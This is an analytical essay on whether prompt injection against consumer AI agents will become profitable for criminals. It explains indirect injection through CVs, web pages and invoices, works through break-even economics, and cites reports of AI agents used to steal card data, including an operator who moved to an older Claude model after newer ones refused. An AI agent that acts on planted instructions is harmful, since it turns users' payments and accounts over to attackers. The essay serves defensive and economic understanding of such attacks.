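# Prompt injection and the criminal economy

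## Prompt injection, AI agents and how online crime makes money

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or developer's. The term dates from 2022, when most language models could only produce text, so an injection could do little damage. Since then, companies have given models tools. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to act on a user's behalf, such as by browsing the web, sending email or making payments. An attacker who redirects an agent gets some use of the mailbox, shop account or card that the user has connected to it.

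That makes prompt injection a security flaw, but not necessarily a profitable one for criminals. Online criminals already earn money from fake login pages, stolen passwords and advertising fraud, and each of these trades has suppliers, running costs and ways of getting the money out. Prompt injection would have to cover similar costs, and probably make a profit, before many criminals had a reason to take it up.

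### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing. A visitor to a company's chatbot might get it to reveal the developer's private instructions or answer questions the developer wanted it to refuse. The attacker usually gains only what that one chatbot can provide.

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. In this attack, the attacker plants instructions in content the model reads while working, such as a web page, email or invoice, and never needs an account on the victim's system. Researchers had previously assumed, they noted, that the user was the one prompting the model. But developers had begun to build applications that fetch web pages and documents and pass them to the model, so anyone who could write something the model would later fetch could now prompt it too.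 They built working examples against Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, and against their own mock applications. These examples showed that the attack was possible, but the paper did not estimate how often it would happen.

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published David C's post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which gives an example from recruitment. A recruiter's software gives a model a set of CVs and tells it to score whether each one meets the job's requirements. One candidate's CV includes a sentence asking the model to approve the application. If the model complies, it has treated the candidate's data as an instruction. The candidate did not have to break into any system, only to send a CV to an employer who had asked for CVs.

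The planted instruction is the payload. To understand how attackers make money, it is useful to sort payloads by what they try to obtain, such as a purchase or transfer, a password, a better ranking for a product, or an undeserved refund. Greshake and colleagues similarly sorted attacks by intended harm in 2023, reasoning that techniques would change but the harms would still be recognisable. Their list includes data theft, fraud, break-ins, malware, manipulated answers and disruption. Some of these have an obvious paying customer, but disruption mostly does not unless the attacker adds a ransom demand.

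They also considered the economics early. Prompt injection needs less skill, money and knowledge of the target model than earlier attacks on machine learning, and they thought this could give attackers a reason to use it. This is a fair point, but it covers only what an attack requires, and an inexpensive attack still has to earn money to be profitable.

Researchers have followed attackers toward indirect prompt injection. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 37 papers on attacks up to October 2025, 20 of which dealt with indirect injection. In 30 of the 37, the attacks aimed to change what the model does or concludes, while only four targeted private data. Criminals might well focus more on private data, since it has a ready market.

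### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

An agent works in a loop, which Wang and colleagues break into steps. The model first receives the developer's standing instructions and the user's request. It may look up stored documents and may reason about what to do. Then it writes a tool call, which names a tool and gives the details to pass to it, such as a search query or the recipient and text of an email. Ordinary software runs the tool. The result comes back as text and is added to everything the model has received so far, and the loop starts again.

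This accumulated text is the model's context. On a long task, much of it may come from people unknown to both the user and the developer. Wang and colleagues count the developer's and user's words as trusted, tool results as untrusted, and stored documents and training data as somewhere in between. A security engineer would want to keep these apart, as conventional programs do by taking different kinds of input through separate channels. Developers put markers between the parts of a model's context, but the model processes the markers and the parts together as a single sequence, and untrusted text can imitate trusted text.

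David C compares the problem with SQL injection, an attack on websites that is nearly 30 years old. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. On a badly built site, an attacker can type database commands into a form that expects, say, a name, and the database will run them. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's entry separately so that the database never treats the entry as a command. This works because commands and data are distinct inside a database.

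A language model has no such distinction between instructions and data. It predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the tokens before it. Developers can train a model to prioritize instructions from the right source, label outside content as data, or run a detector over that content. These measures help, but David C describes them as attempts to impose the distinction on a technology that lacks it, and concludes that there may never be a complete fix of the kind that SQL injection has. The post uses an older term, "confused deputy", for a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable".

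An agent can't simply ignore every instruction it finds in outside content, because much useful work consists of acting on that content. A user who asks an agent to pay the plumber's invoice wants it to take the amount and account number from the invoice. Wang and colleagues call such jobs context-dependent tasks, and found that existing tests of defences mostly leave them out. Many defences score well on those tests because they keep the agent from using what it reads, and they do worse when a task depends on it. Human bookkeepers have the same difficulty with false invoices, but they can phone the plumber to check.

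A model that "cannot reliably tell" may still get it right 99 times in 100, so none of this shows how often an agent will fail. The rate matters to criminals because an attack that could earn them a living when agents fail one time in ten may be a waste of time when they fail one time in ten thousand. The compliance rate measures this failure as the share of trials in which a model follows a planted instruction.

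### What consumer agents can reach

Until recently, few people had AI agents that an attacker could use to rob them. That changed in the autumn of 2026. Meta launched Muse, a personal agent for adults, on 8 September. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) explains that a chatbot might help its user word an email, whereas an agent can in theory receive a colleague's message, work out a reply and send it. Muse can also book travel, fill in forms and negotiate for its user.

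Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in the first month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports further figures from the same call. A quarter of those who have set up Muse use it every day, which would be about 2.5 million people. The most common use is shopping, and the average purchase is over $200. In the first week, Meta had to ask Stripe, which processes the payments, to raise credit limits because spending was higher than anyone had expected.

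OpenAI's competing agents, called Dots, arrived later in September for subscribers paying $100 a month. On 2 December OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 and, for the first time, to users in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases, though Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, notes that this depends on which accounts and services the user has given them access to. Both products can also access logins and calendar events, according to Parvez (2026) in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*.

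These figures come from the companies themselves, and they overstate the number of people worth robbing. An account opened out of curiosity, with no mailbox or card attached, is of little use to a thief. Still, a product on which millions of people spend $200 at a time is a more attractive target than the search chatbot that Greshake and colleagues examined in 2023.

Sheasha (2026) writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that Muse "will sometimes be attacked via the data it reads", and Meta designed the surrounding software on the assumption that an attack may be under way. The company also offers outside researchers up to $130,000 for reporting a successful prompt injection that affects one user. This is one of the few published prices for such an attack, and it helps in estimating what a criminal would need to earn.

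### The criminal supply chain

In the 1980s a hacker typically built the tools, broke into the system and did it mostly for the challenge. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, describe how that turned into an industry. As larger communities formed in the 1990s, beginners started to use tools that others had written and that they themselves barely understood. A market in tools followed. The tools were hard to operate, so a second market grew up in helping customers to set them up, and eventually the makers found it more profitable to sell access and assistance together than to sell the tool. The result was crime-as-a-service: the sale or rental of criminal tools, access and support to people who could not build them. (Their account concerns the underground of forums and chat channels. Organised crime groups and government hackers work differently.)

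The chain starts with toolmakers. A typical product is the phishing kit, a ready-made package of fake login pages and supporting software that its maker sells or rents to fraudsters. A kit might imitate a parcel company's payment page and collect the card numbers that visitors type in. The maker earns money from fees and may never deal with a victim.

The next group sells access. Someone with ten thousand stolen passwords cannot exploit them all, and may not know how to exploit any of them. Such people can sell stolen passwords, login sessions and access keys on a credential market. For example, a thief can sell the password to a stranger's shop account, which has a card saved in it, to someone who specialises in shop fraud.

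The buyers are the fraudsters, who use the access to make money by ordering goods, draining balances or impersonating the account's owner. Some fraudsters don't need a stolen account. In advertising fraud, a fraudster sets up a website, sells advertising space on it, and has software load the pages repeatedly, collecting payment for advertisements that no real customer saw or clicked.

The last step is cash-out, which turns stolen access or funds into money the criminal can keep and spend. This can be difficult because a transfer from a victim's bank leaves a record that leads to another account, and the bank may freeze that account before anyone can empty it. Criminals therefore use money mules, people who receive stolen funds in their accounts and pass them on. A student who answers an advertisement for easy work from home, receives £2,000 and forwards £1,800 of it to a stranger is a money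 mule, whether or not the student knows the money is stolen.

Hughes and colleagues list cashing out, administration and customer service among the dull logistical jobs that stop many criminal businesses from growing, especially while police, banks and hosting companies are working to make those jobs harder. Prompt injection gives criminals a new way to access an account or trigger a payment, but they still need somewhere to receive the money and someone to withdraw it.

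Criminals also rarely invent new classes of attack, according to Hughes and colleagues, who draw on earlier research. Academics, security companies and governments develop most of them, and criminals show ingenuity later, in adapting mature techniques and finding business models for them. Indirect prompt injection started this way, with a paper by university researchers and a security firm.

Hughes and colleagues use a model in which a criminal technique needs certain preconditions and must then overcome barriers to entry such as skill. It also has to find a way to grow, survive bottlenecks, and meet absent or ineffective defenders, until competition limits the profits. Widely used agents look like the missing precondition for prompt injection. The skill barrier may be low, if Greshake and colleagues were right that the attack requires little of it. The later stages, which determine most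 of the profit, are harder to judge.

### What an attack is worth

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a simple equation for the value of an attack to someone who is in it for the money. They call it a toy model and adapt it from earlier work on the economics of security:

$$\text{value} = (\text{profit per exploit} \times \text{number of victims}) - \text{cost of developing the attack}$$

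An exploit here is one use of a flaw against one victim, and the development cost includes finding the flaw. An attacker can profit more by making more from each victim, reaching more victims, or spending less at the start. Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for their return, does well on all three counts because victims pay a lot, nearly every computer holds files that somebody wants back, and criminals can get ready-made tools for running the ransom.

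The equation also explains why criminals prefer popular software. An attack on a program with 10,000 users costs less to develop than an attack on one with 10 million, but nowhere near a thousand times less, so the small program is seldom worth attacking. Carlini and colleagues argue that language models could change this by making tailored attacks cheap. The advantage of attacking popular software already applies to prompt injection to some extent, because a few companies' agents serve millions of people each. A payload that works on one user's agent has a fair chance of working on the next user's, at least until the company changes the model or the software around it.

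Two quantities that matter a great deal here have no term of their own in the equation. One is the success rate. Carlini and colleagues discuss failure only as a proportional loss: if 10% of attempts fail, the attacker loses 10% of the value. That is a reasonable shortcut when most attempts succeed, and a risky one when most may fail. The other is the share of the takings that survives cash-out. In their model the expense of turning an exploit into money is already inside "profit per exploit", where it is easy to overlook. With both terms added, the equation becomes

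$$V = (N \times s \times g \times k) - C$$

where $N$ is the number of agents that read the payload, $s$ is the success rate, $g$ is the gross takings from one success, $k$ is the share of those takings that the criminal keeps, and $C$ is the cost of developing and running the attack. The additions change the meaning of the older terms slightly. $N$ now counts everyone exposed, where the original counted only actual victims, and $g$ has to be the amount before any losses in cash-out, or those losses would come off twice.

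An agent that complies with a payload may still reach a confirmation step, where it needs the user's approval before acting. If the user refuses, the attack fails even though the model didn't resist it. For payments, the success rate $s$ will therefore often be lower than the compliance rate that researchers measure in a model, and how much lower depends on how carefully people read what they approve.

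As an invented example, suppose an attack costs $10,000 to develop and run, each success takes $200 (roughly the average Muse purchase), and the criminal keeps half. Each success then brings in $100, so the break-even point is 100 successes. If the payload works on one agent in a hundred, 10,000 agents have to read it for the criminal to break even. If it works on one in a thousand, 100,000 do. Now suppose the success rate stays at one in a hundred, but banks and shops reverse so many payments that the criminal keeps only 5%. The break-even point rises to 1,000 successes, and again 100,000 agents have to read the payload. Making the model ten times harder to fool therefore reduces the criminal's income by as much as cutting the share the criminal keeps to a tenth.

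Meta pays a maximum bounty of $130,000 for a single reported injection. A criminal who keeps $100 per successful attack would need 1,300 successes to match that, before subtracting any costs. This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of reporting, because $130,000 is the maximum award and a criminal can keep using a flaw until somebody notices. However, a researcher who reports the flaw avoids the work of recruiting money mules.

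A positive $V$ would not be enough on its own, because the people who might carry out these attacks already have other work. One view is that criminals have little reason to switch while phishing and stolen passwords still pay. This depends on whether an hour spent on prompt injection earns more than an hour spent on the methods they know. A second view is that toolmakers will package injection and rent it out as they do phishing kits, so the individual fraudster's skill and effort will stop mattering. That would require a payload to keep working across different agents and through their updates for long enough to be worth selling. A third view is that moving the money is the real limit, whatever the success rate. Its supporters disagree with the other two camps about how much of the takings banks, shops and payment companies can block or recover.

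## The view that criminals have little reason to switch

The case for this view begins with the fact that most internet users get through any given year unharmed, even though plenty of people choose weak passwords and click on things they shouldn't. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) argues that actual harm falls so far short of possible harm because many attacks that would work on somebody would still lose money.

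### An attack has to pay on average

Most people with weak spots in their security don't lose money to attackers. Security engineers often reason from the weakest link, assuming that an attacker will find it and get in there, however strong everything else is. That is sensible for a determined enemy targeting a particular person, but if it held for all attackers, anyone with a weak spot would eventually lose money.

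Florêncio and Herley point out that the typical internet attacker targets a great many people at once. Notes on their 2011 talk, posted on the blog rud.is, describe a model in which a population of attackers faces a population of users, and an attacker goes ahead only if the expected gain exceeds the expected loss. The attacker earns the average return over everyone attacked, which depends on all the users' precautions combined. Florêncio and Herley call this a sum-of-effort defence.

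Their example is the name of a person's dog, which might occasionally get an attacker into a bank account. Suppose (the figures are invented) that finding one dog's name takes $2 worth of work, that one name in a thousand gives access to an account, and that each such account yields $500. Researching a million people would cost $2 million and give access to a thousand accounts, yielding $500,000, so the attacker would lose $1.5 million. The attacker couldn't target only those thousand people, because doing the research is the only way to learn who they are.

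Prompt injection partly avoids this problem. Text planted on a web page costs the attacker the same whether ten agents read it or ten thousand, and the attacker does not have to research each victim. The argument still applies if the success rate or the takings are so low that the average return falls below the cost of developing and maintaining the attack.

A profitable attack also has to compete with more profitable ones. A fraudster who clears $3,000 a week from phishing has no reason to spend that week on prompt injection for a $1,000 profit. Proofpoint, which sells email security, has remarked that attacking people still works. As long as it does, criminals have little reason to switch unless injection earns them more.

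Attackers also leave most known software flaws unexploited. Visa's *Project Glasswing* reports that fewer than 1% of publicly catalogued flaws are under active exploitation, and Visa uses the figure to argue for fixing the important ones first. The figure is a weak guide to prompt injection, though. A catalogue contains thousands of flaws in obscure programs that nobody would bother to attack, while injection is one kind of flaw that affects every agent, including those with millions of users.

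Applying the 2011 argument to agents raises a more serious difficulty. A sum-of-effort defence works because users differ: one has a strong password, another checks every bank statement, a third has no money. Several million people with the same company's agent have much the same model reading their mail. Their accounts and habits still vary, but a payload that gets past the model for one of them may well do so for a large share of the rest. The success rate could therefore jump from almost nothing to a worthwhile level overnight, and drop back just as fast when the company changes the model. Averaging across users protects people less in that situation, though an attack must still be profitable, and more profitable than the alternatives.

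### The work-averse attacker

Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci have described a "work-averse" attacker, who keeps using old tools as long as they make money. A new attack costs a lot before it brings in anything, while an old one has already covered its development costs, so this attacker waits even when a better method is known to exist.

*Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (Allodi, 2017) examines the trade in exploits on a Russian criminal market from July 2010 to April 2017. Allodi spent about six months building a believable identity to join the market. Most of the exploits used known software flaws to infect large numbers of computers, and prices ranged from $150 to $8,000. New exploits arrived considerably more slowly than people in security often assumed. The average flaw in the sample became public in December 2012, and the average exploit for one went on sale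 in June 2014, though some very old flaws lengthen that gap.

Allodi also compared the market with attack records from the security company Symantec. Exploits that traders discussed more were more likely to turn up in attacks. High prices held back large-scale use, much as the work-averse model would suggest. But sellers were getting faster at adding exploits for selected new flaws, and renting out exploits seemed to cut the cost of using them drastically. A buyer who can rent avoids the large initial cost that makes the work-averse attacker wait.

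Meta's maximum bounty of $130,000 is about 16 times the highest price in Allodi's market. The comparison is rough, since the exploits sold there are old and most used flaws that were already public, which makes them cheaper. Still, somebody who finds an injection that works on Muse might earn more by reporting it to Meta than by selling it to the kind of fraudster who bought from that market.

### What criminals discuss on their forums

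Hughes and colleagues came closest to testing this view directly when they looked for signs that criminals were taking up generative AI. They searched CrimeBB, a Cambridge Cybercrime Centre collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, covering over 15 years. They looked for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt", and kept the discussion threads that began after November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. That left 97,895 threads up to 10 December 2025.

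Software sorted the threads into topics, and two researchers read about 3,200 of them closely. One of the researchers then read more than 20,000 further discussions. The team later added data up to 10 July 2026 and read another 575 threads.

They set out two possible futures in advance. In the first, the "Stand-Alone Complex", named after a science-fiction series, somebody packages a whole criminal business into AI agents and sells it as a crime gang in a box. Buyers would need few skills and few partners. In the second, "Vibercrime", criminals use AI piecemeal, mostly to help with coding. More beginners might get started and skilled people might work faster, but business models would stay the same.

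Neither had fully arrived. AI was used mainly in schemes that were already automated and earned little per attempt: filling websites with text to collect advertising income, running social media bots, selling AI-written e-books, and romance fraud. Some of these schemes made only a few hundred dollars a week and still took a lot of manual editing. Hughes and colleagues found little sign of disruption on the technical side. Beginners got more from ready-made scripts than from coding assistants, because they could not tell when the assistant's code was wrong. Users were very interested in "Dark AI", chatbots sold as having no restrictions, but few reported doing anything useful with them. The apparent makers of one such product admitted it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT.

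By the first half of 2026, forum users were widely using Claude for ordinary programming, but this did not make them rich. Hughes and colleagues describe a recurring type of thread in which someone announces a finished AI-assisted project and then complains that they can't make money from it. Forum users also used agents, mostly for dull administrative work and running bots.

Hughes and colleagues saw no discussion of practical ways to exploit legitimate companies' use of language models, which would include prompt injection. The only exception was minor talk about badly made websites that AI had helped to build. When forum users mentioned attacks on corporate chatbots, they were passing on news stories. Some users did try to get chatbots to recommend their brands or websites, a related aim that grew out of their existing trade in search rankings.

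One post from late 2025 comes closer. Its writer hesitated to use an attack without knowing "if bots actually process these payloads, or just scrape it and move on". The quotation doesn't identify the attack, and the researchers reworded all quotations to protect the people who wrote them. But someone considering prompt injection would need to answer the same question, because an attacker who doesn't know the success rate can't tell whether the attack will be profitable.

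The topic counts are weak evidence of absence. The software needed at least ten related threads to form a topic and left the rest unsorted, so a new subject with only a handful of threads would not have shown up. In a check against forum boards that were openly about AI, 43.7% of threads were left unsorted. The reading is better evidence and covered a great deal of material, but only from forums that anyone can join. It missed invite-only groups and more serious criminals, and anyone with a profitable secret has good reason to keep quiet.

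Hughes and colleagues reply that a technique that worked would have produced a second market in tools, guides and help, as earlier techniques did, and that at least some of it would have reached the open forums. This seems right for a technique that has had time to spread, but it is less convincing for the first few months, when few people know the technique works.

A bigger problem is that even the later sample ends in July 2026, two months before Meta launched Muse and OpenAI launched Dots. Few people then had a consumer agent worth attacking. Criminals who ignored injection in 2025 may have wanted to avoid the work, or they may have noticed that there was little to steal.

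### Six stages, applied to injection

Hughes and colleagues use a model of criminal innovation from Ross Anderson and three colleagues, who had compared cybercrime to entrepreneurship. The model has six stages, from preconditions to saturation, the point where competition limits growth. Criminals go through these stages under worse conditions than ordinary start-ups. They have no significant outside investors, news of what works spreads poorly, and they attract police attention. Many experiments therefore fail early, and the successful ones take a long time to mature.

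The analysis below extends Hughes and colleagues' six-stage model to prompt injection. They did not do this themselves, and much of the analysis is judgement.

The preconditions are now in place, since millions of people have agents, which was not true a year ago.

Prompt injection has lower barriers to entry than most hacking because an injection is written in ordinary language. But an attacker has to find one that works on a current commercial agent, and find another after each update. Jailbreaks, which get a model to do what its maker trained it to refuse, are a rough comparison. After late 2024, forum users complained that working jailbreaks were hard to find and usually lasted a week or a few days. Injections have a different aim and may last longer or shorter, but if they lasted about as long, the development cost in the break-even calculation would recur roughly every week.

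One planted text can reach many agents, but to scale up, the attacker needs the right agents to read it while they have both the tools and the permission to do something valuable. A phishing gang sends its message to a list of addresses and can count the passwords that come back, whereas an attacker who plants a text and hears nothing may not know whether the agents resisted it or never saw it.

Cash-out is the obvious bottleneck, since an agent's purchase goes through the same card networks and delivery companies as anyone else's.

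Defenders against prompt injection are unusually well placed, at least in principle. The company that runs an agent can inspect what the model reads and does, and can change the software for every user at once, though it may not use that position well. Defense against phishing is split among email providers, banks, browser makers and the victims themselves, who each see part of the attack.

Saturation is too far off to judge. If prompt injection became profitable, other criminals would copy it, and users who had lost money might stop giving their agents access to a card. Forum users have already complained of a similar problem in romance fraud, where they said automated chat had made victims more suspicious.

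On this reading, injection has passed the first stage and may be partway through the second. That fits the view that criminals won't switch soon. But any new technique, including one that later succeeds, would probably be at roughly this point three months after its main targets appeared.

### Card theft at $25 a scan

Evidence from September 2026 weakened the view that criminals dabble in AI and get little from it. The security company Gambit recovered a server belonging to a criminal who was using AI agents to break into online shops. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) reports that the operator took more than 600,000 unexpired card records from two companies. In six days of mid-September, the operator started 105 attack projects and gained some level of access to at least 27 companies.

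The operator used the agents to break into systems that had ordinary security flaws, without using prompt injection. This took little work from the operator, who typed 1,951 instructions over 260 sessions, or a few per target, most of them short.

The often-quoted $25 is the mean cost of 101 completed scans for weaknesses ($25.46, with a range from $3.13 to $79.31), and most of what it bought was a report on a target. Sela puts the AI bill for the whole campaign, which lasted about seven weeks, at $12,000 to $18,000, or two to three cents for each of the 600,000 cards. That estimate excludes the operator's time and other expenses. All the cards came from two of the many companies attacked, so another operator spending the same amount might have obtained far fewer.

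Sela calls Gambit's report interim. Part of the evidence is the agents' own logs, which could be wrong, although Gambit checked a substantial part of them against the stolen data and live websites. *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan* (Constantin, 2026) notes that The Next Web had not independently verified the findings. Gambit also sells security products, and Hughes and colleagues warn that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as major trends. The operation Gambit describes doesn't look like a small experiment, but it is the work of one operator.

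A similar case followed in November. *737,793 Payment Cards Found on Server Linked to AI-Assisted Attacks* (Paganini, 2026) reports that SOCRadar, another security company, uncovered an AI-assisted campaign against payment processors. According to ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026), the 737,793 stolen cards came from three processors, and 400,250 of them had not expired. SOCRadar had only medium confidence that agents extracted the cards. It had not seen the cards listed for sale, so there is no figure for what the thief earned, and there is none in Gambit's case either.

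These cases count against the view in one respect, because it implies that work-averse criminals will be slow to switch, and at least one of them was running hundreds of agent sessions by the summer of 2026. That operator's campaign goes back to July, when the later forum sample ends. Either practice changed quickly after that or people like this operator don't discuss their work on open forums. In either case, the forums are a less reliable warning of what criminals will do next.

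In another respect, the cases support this view. The operator used a new tool for a very old crime. Stolen cards already have established buyers and uses, and people who know how to turn them into money, so the agents only had to make the stealing cheaper. To use injection, a criminal would have to change both the target and the method, and perhaps find new buyers.

Cheaper card theft also raises the amount that injection has to earn, even if injection itself is as profitable as before. If the operator in Gambit's case keeps 10 cents (an invented figure) for each of the 600,000 cards, he makes $60,000, or $45,000 after an AI bill of $15,000. The injection attack in the earlier invented example cost $10,000 and earned $100 per success, so it broke even at 100 successes. To match the $45,000 from stealing cards, it would need 550. If one agent in a hundred complies and completes the theft,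 55,000 agents have to read the payload instead of 10,000.

This advantage may not last. If many people can steal cards for a few cents each, the price of stolen cards should fall, and banks will probably cancel them faster. Hughes and colleagues saw this kind of crowding in the market for automated web content, where people responded to falling returns by producing even more. Card thieves whose income shrank would have a reason to look at other methods, which could include injection.

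The Gambit case also fits one of the more hopeful findings from the forums. Hughes and colleagues concluded that the restrictions AI companies build into their models slow criminals down, even when people can get around them. According to Sela, the operator ran part of the campaign on an older Claude model because newer ones had refused the requests. The refusals didn't stop the campaign, but they limited the operator's choice of tools, and each such limit makes the work a little harder.

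### What would refute the view

A single successful theft by injection would not refute this view, which allows for curious individuals, researchers' demonstrations and the occasional lucky theft. Florêncio and Herley similarly accept that some bank accounts can be opened with the name of the owner's dog. Hughes and colleagues make a related point about laboratory results, citing Rowhammer, an intricate attack on computer memory that researchers know well but that hardly features in ordinary crime. One success by a well-funded team is a poor guide to what fraudsters can do every week.

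This view is about where criminals put their time and money, so the best evidence against it would be established fraud groups moving staff or spending from phishing or stolen cards to prompt injection. Outsiders rarely see a criminal's accounts, but such a move should leave traces. Groups would recruit people for injection work and buy payloads repeatedly, even after an agent company's update had broken the last batch. Investigators would link a series of thefts to the same people. Guides and paid support would begin to appear on the forums, as Hughes and colleagues say they would expect for any technique that really worked. Google's scan of web pages looks for planted instructions, but these may be pranks or tests and don't necessarily mean that anyone is making a living from them.

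Hughes and colleagues think new criminal markets are likely to emerge if most mainstream companies get agents to automate their work fully. They suggest that the failure of most companies to do so may explain their lukewarm findings on new targets. Their advice, "don't panic", was about the evidence up to the middle of 2026. Another year of silence on the forums, with tens of millions of people using agents to shop, would support the view much more strongly than the silence so far.

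Prompt injection could also spread in a way that is harder to notice. If the maker of a phishing kit added injection to the next version, a fraud group that rents the kit might not have to reassign anyone or learn anything new.

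## The view that injection tools will be sold like phishing kits

A fraudster who rents a phishing kit doesn't need to know how to build a fake login page. People who expect a service market in prompt injection think that renting out tools would spread the technique in the same way. Even a criminal who dislikes work might rent an injection tool for a month and go back to phishing if it didn't make money. Most fraudsters wouldn't need to understand language models, as long as a few toolmakers did and found it worthwhile to sell their tools.

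### How criminal tools moved from craft to rental

Spammers in the 1990s collected the addresses, sent the email, built the online shop, stored the goods, took the payments and answered the customers themselves. Thomas, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization*, draw on earlier research to explain how criminals came to divide up this work. Sancho, in *Examining the Thriving Underground Software Business*, describes the move from home-made to purchased software in much the same way as Hughes and colleagues do.

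By 2015, someone selling imitation handbags on Twitter could outsource almost every part of the business. One supplier sold fake accounts in bulk and paid other people to solve the CAPTCHAs that block automated sign-ups. Another group took the orders, processed the cards and arranged delivery. The spammer only had to post links and collect a commission, typically 30% to 50% of each sale in this trade.

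Exploit kits developed in the same way. An exploit kit infects the computers of people who visit a web page, using a package of attacks on browser flaws. To use one, a criminal needs visitors, a working exploit and a malicious program to install, and by the early 2010s different suppliers sold each of these. Renting a server with the leading kit, Blackhole, cost $50 a day, while a licence cost $700 for three months or $1,500 for a year. Customers who didn't want to deal with exploits could buy already infected computers, at $100 to $180 per thousand in the United States and Britain and less than $10 per thousand in countries outside Europe.

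Russian police arrested Blackhole's alleged author in 2013, when the kit accounted for about 30% of the websites that infected visitors in this way. Other kits soon replaced it. Similarly, after the source code leaked for Zeus, a program for stealing bank logins, other people built imitations. Once criminals were used to renting tools, the trade could survive losing its best-known supplier.

Thomas and colleagues divide criminal businesses into profit centres and support centres. A profit centre takes money from victims, as card theft does. A support centre sells tools or services to other criminals, and lasts only while money keeps coming in from victims. A seller of injection tools would be a support centre, so a lasting market needs customers who make money by attacking people's agents. Beginners might spend their savings on the tools for a while, but they stop buying if they earn nothing.

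This history is incomplete because researchers could see what criminals offered for sale much more easily than what they bought. Thomas and colleagues left open whether criminals in general had taken up these services, and three years later Van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues (2018) were still asking which parts of cybercrime had become commodities. Exploit kits are one of the better-supported cases of a commodity, because researchers found a small number of kits behind most infections of this kind.

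### Why injection could follow

A toolmaker can spread the cost of developing an attack over many customers. In the earlier invented example, a fraudster working alone spent $10,000 and needed 100 successes, at $100 each, to break even. If a toolmaker spends that $10,000 instead and rents the attack to 100 customers at $150 a month, the toolmaker takes in $15,000 in the first month, and each customer needs only two successes to cover that month's fee.

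Selling injection tools works best when one tool fits many victims. Exploit kit makers had to include a range of exploits, but a single working injection might serve every customer because so many people use agents from the same few companies.

Some injection attacks also remove the need to fool a person. Someone who rents an excellent phishing kit can still earn nothing, because the victim has to open the message, believe it and type in a password. If an agent reads the message and acts on it, the victim may never see it. But if the agent has to ask for confirmation first, the attacker would still need the victim to approve something that looks wrong, or at least unfamiliar.

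But prompt injections are written in ordinary language, and people don't usually rent what they can easily write themselves. A phishing kit saves its customer days of work on web pages and hosting, whereas a planted instruction may be only a few sentences long. A seller could instead offer knowledge of which instructions currently work on which agents. That may well be worth paying for, but it goes out of date, and a customer who has seen the instructions can copy them.

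### Attacking widely and attacking deeply

Carlini and colleagues argue more broadly that language models could free attackers from a choice they have generally had to make between breadth and depth. A broad attack reaches millions of people with the same crude approach, like the letter from a Nigerian prince. A deep attack studies one valuable target, such as a bank, and takes a lot of skilled work. Most people are safe from deep attacks because nobody would spend that much effort on them. Language models, they argue, could do the studying cheaply enough for an attacker to make deep attacks on many people.

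They tested part of this on about half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The task was to find passwords, card numbers and other secrets, as a thief might after breaking into a mailbox. For comparison, they used an existing tool of the kind companies use to stop staff from leaking such data.

| | Older tool | Language model |
|---|---|---|
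| Passwords found | About 300 | Over 600 |
| Share of finds that were really passwords | Just below 70% | Above 95% |
| Cost of processing all the emails | $1.50 | Roughly $60 to $100 |

The language model found twice as many passwords as the older tool but cost at least 40 times as much. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a thief would do better with the language model if a password was worth more than $0.40, or a card number more than $4.48. This assumes that removing the older tool's mistakes costs nothing, which favours the older tool. The emails are more than 20 years old, and people now send passwords by email much less often, so the exact numbers won't apply to a modern mailbox.

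The advantage was larger in other languages. When the researchers translated a sample of the documents into Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin, the older tool found only 21 passwords, while the language model's count changed by no more than 6% in any language. This matters for a rented tool because its customers may live anywhere and may not read their victims' language.

The second part of the test was harder than finding passwords, which have a recognisable form. Carlini and colleagues gave a model all of each employee's emails and asked it to describe the people that employee wrote to. It correctly identified a man who was having an affair with a colleague. A blackmailer could use that information, and a keyword search would probably have missed it. Only one model they tried could do this reliably, and running it on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars.

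They also gave a model the code of 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. For $270, it reported 54 possible flaws. People checked them and confirmed 19, three of them serious. Extensions with so few users had seldom been worth a criminal's time before.

In May 2025, Carlini and colleagues considered several of these attacks too expensive to run widely, but expected prices to fall. One of the cheap models in the password test was more accurate than the original GPT-4 and cost less than a hundredth as much. In September 2026, the operator in the Gambit case paid about $25 for a scan of a company, which suggests that criminals can now afford some of this work.

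If the argument is right, a toolmaker's customers could earn more per victim and therefore pay more for tools. A traditional kit treats every victim alike because its maker knows nothing about them, while a language model can sort through whatever the customer steals. However, this helps phishing as much as injection, because someone who gets into a mailbox with a stolen password can have a model search it just as cheaply. The Enron test is therefore better evidence for a growing market in criminal tools than for injection tools winning a large share of it.

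### Generators from $150 a month

In July 2026, there was evidence that some people had started selling injection tools. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes advertisements on closed criminal forums for tools that generate content with planted instructions. There were four kinds, for emails, PDF documents, calendar invitations and web pages. Subscriptions started at around $150 a month, and sellers were still developing and refining the tools.

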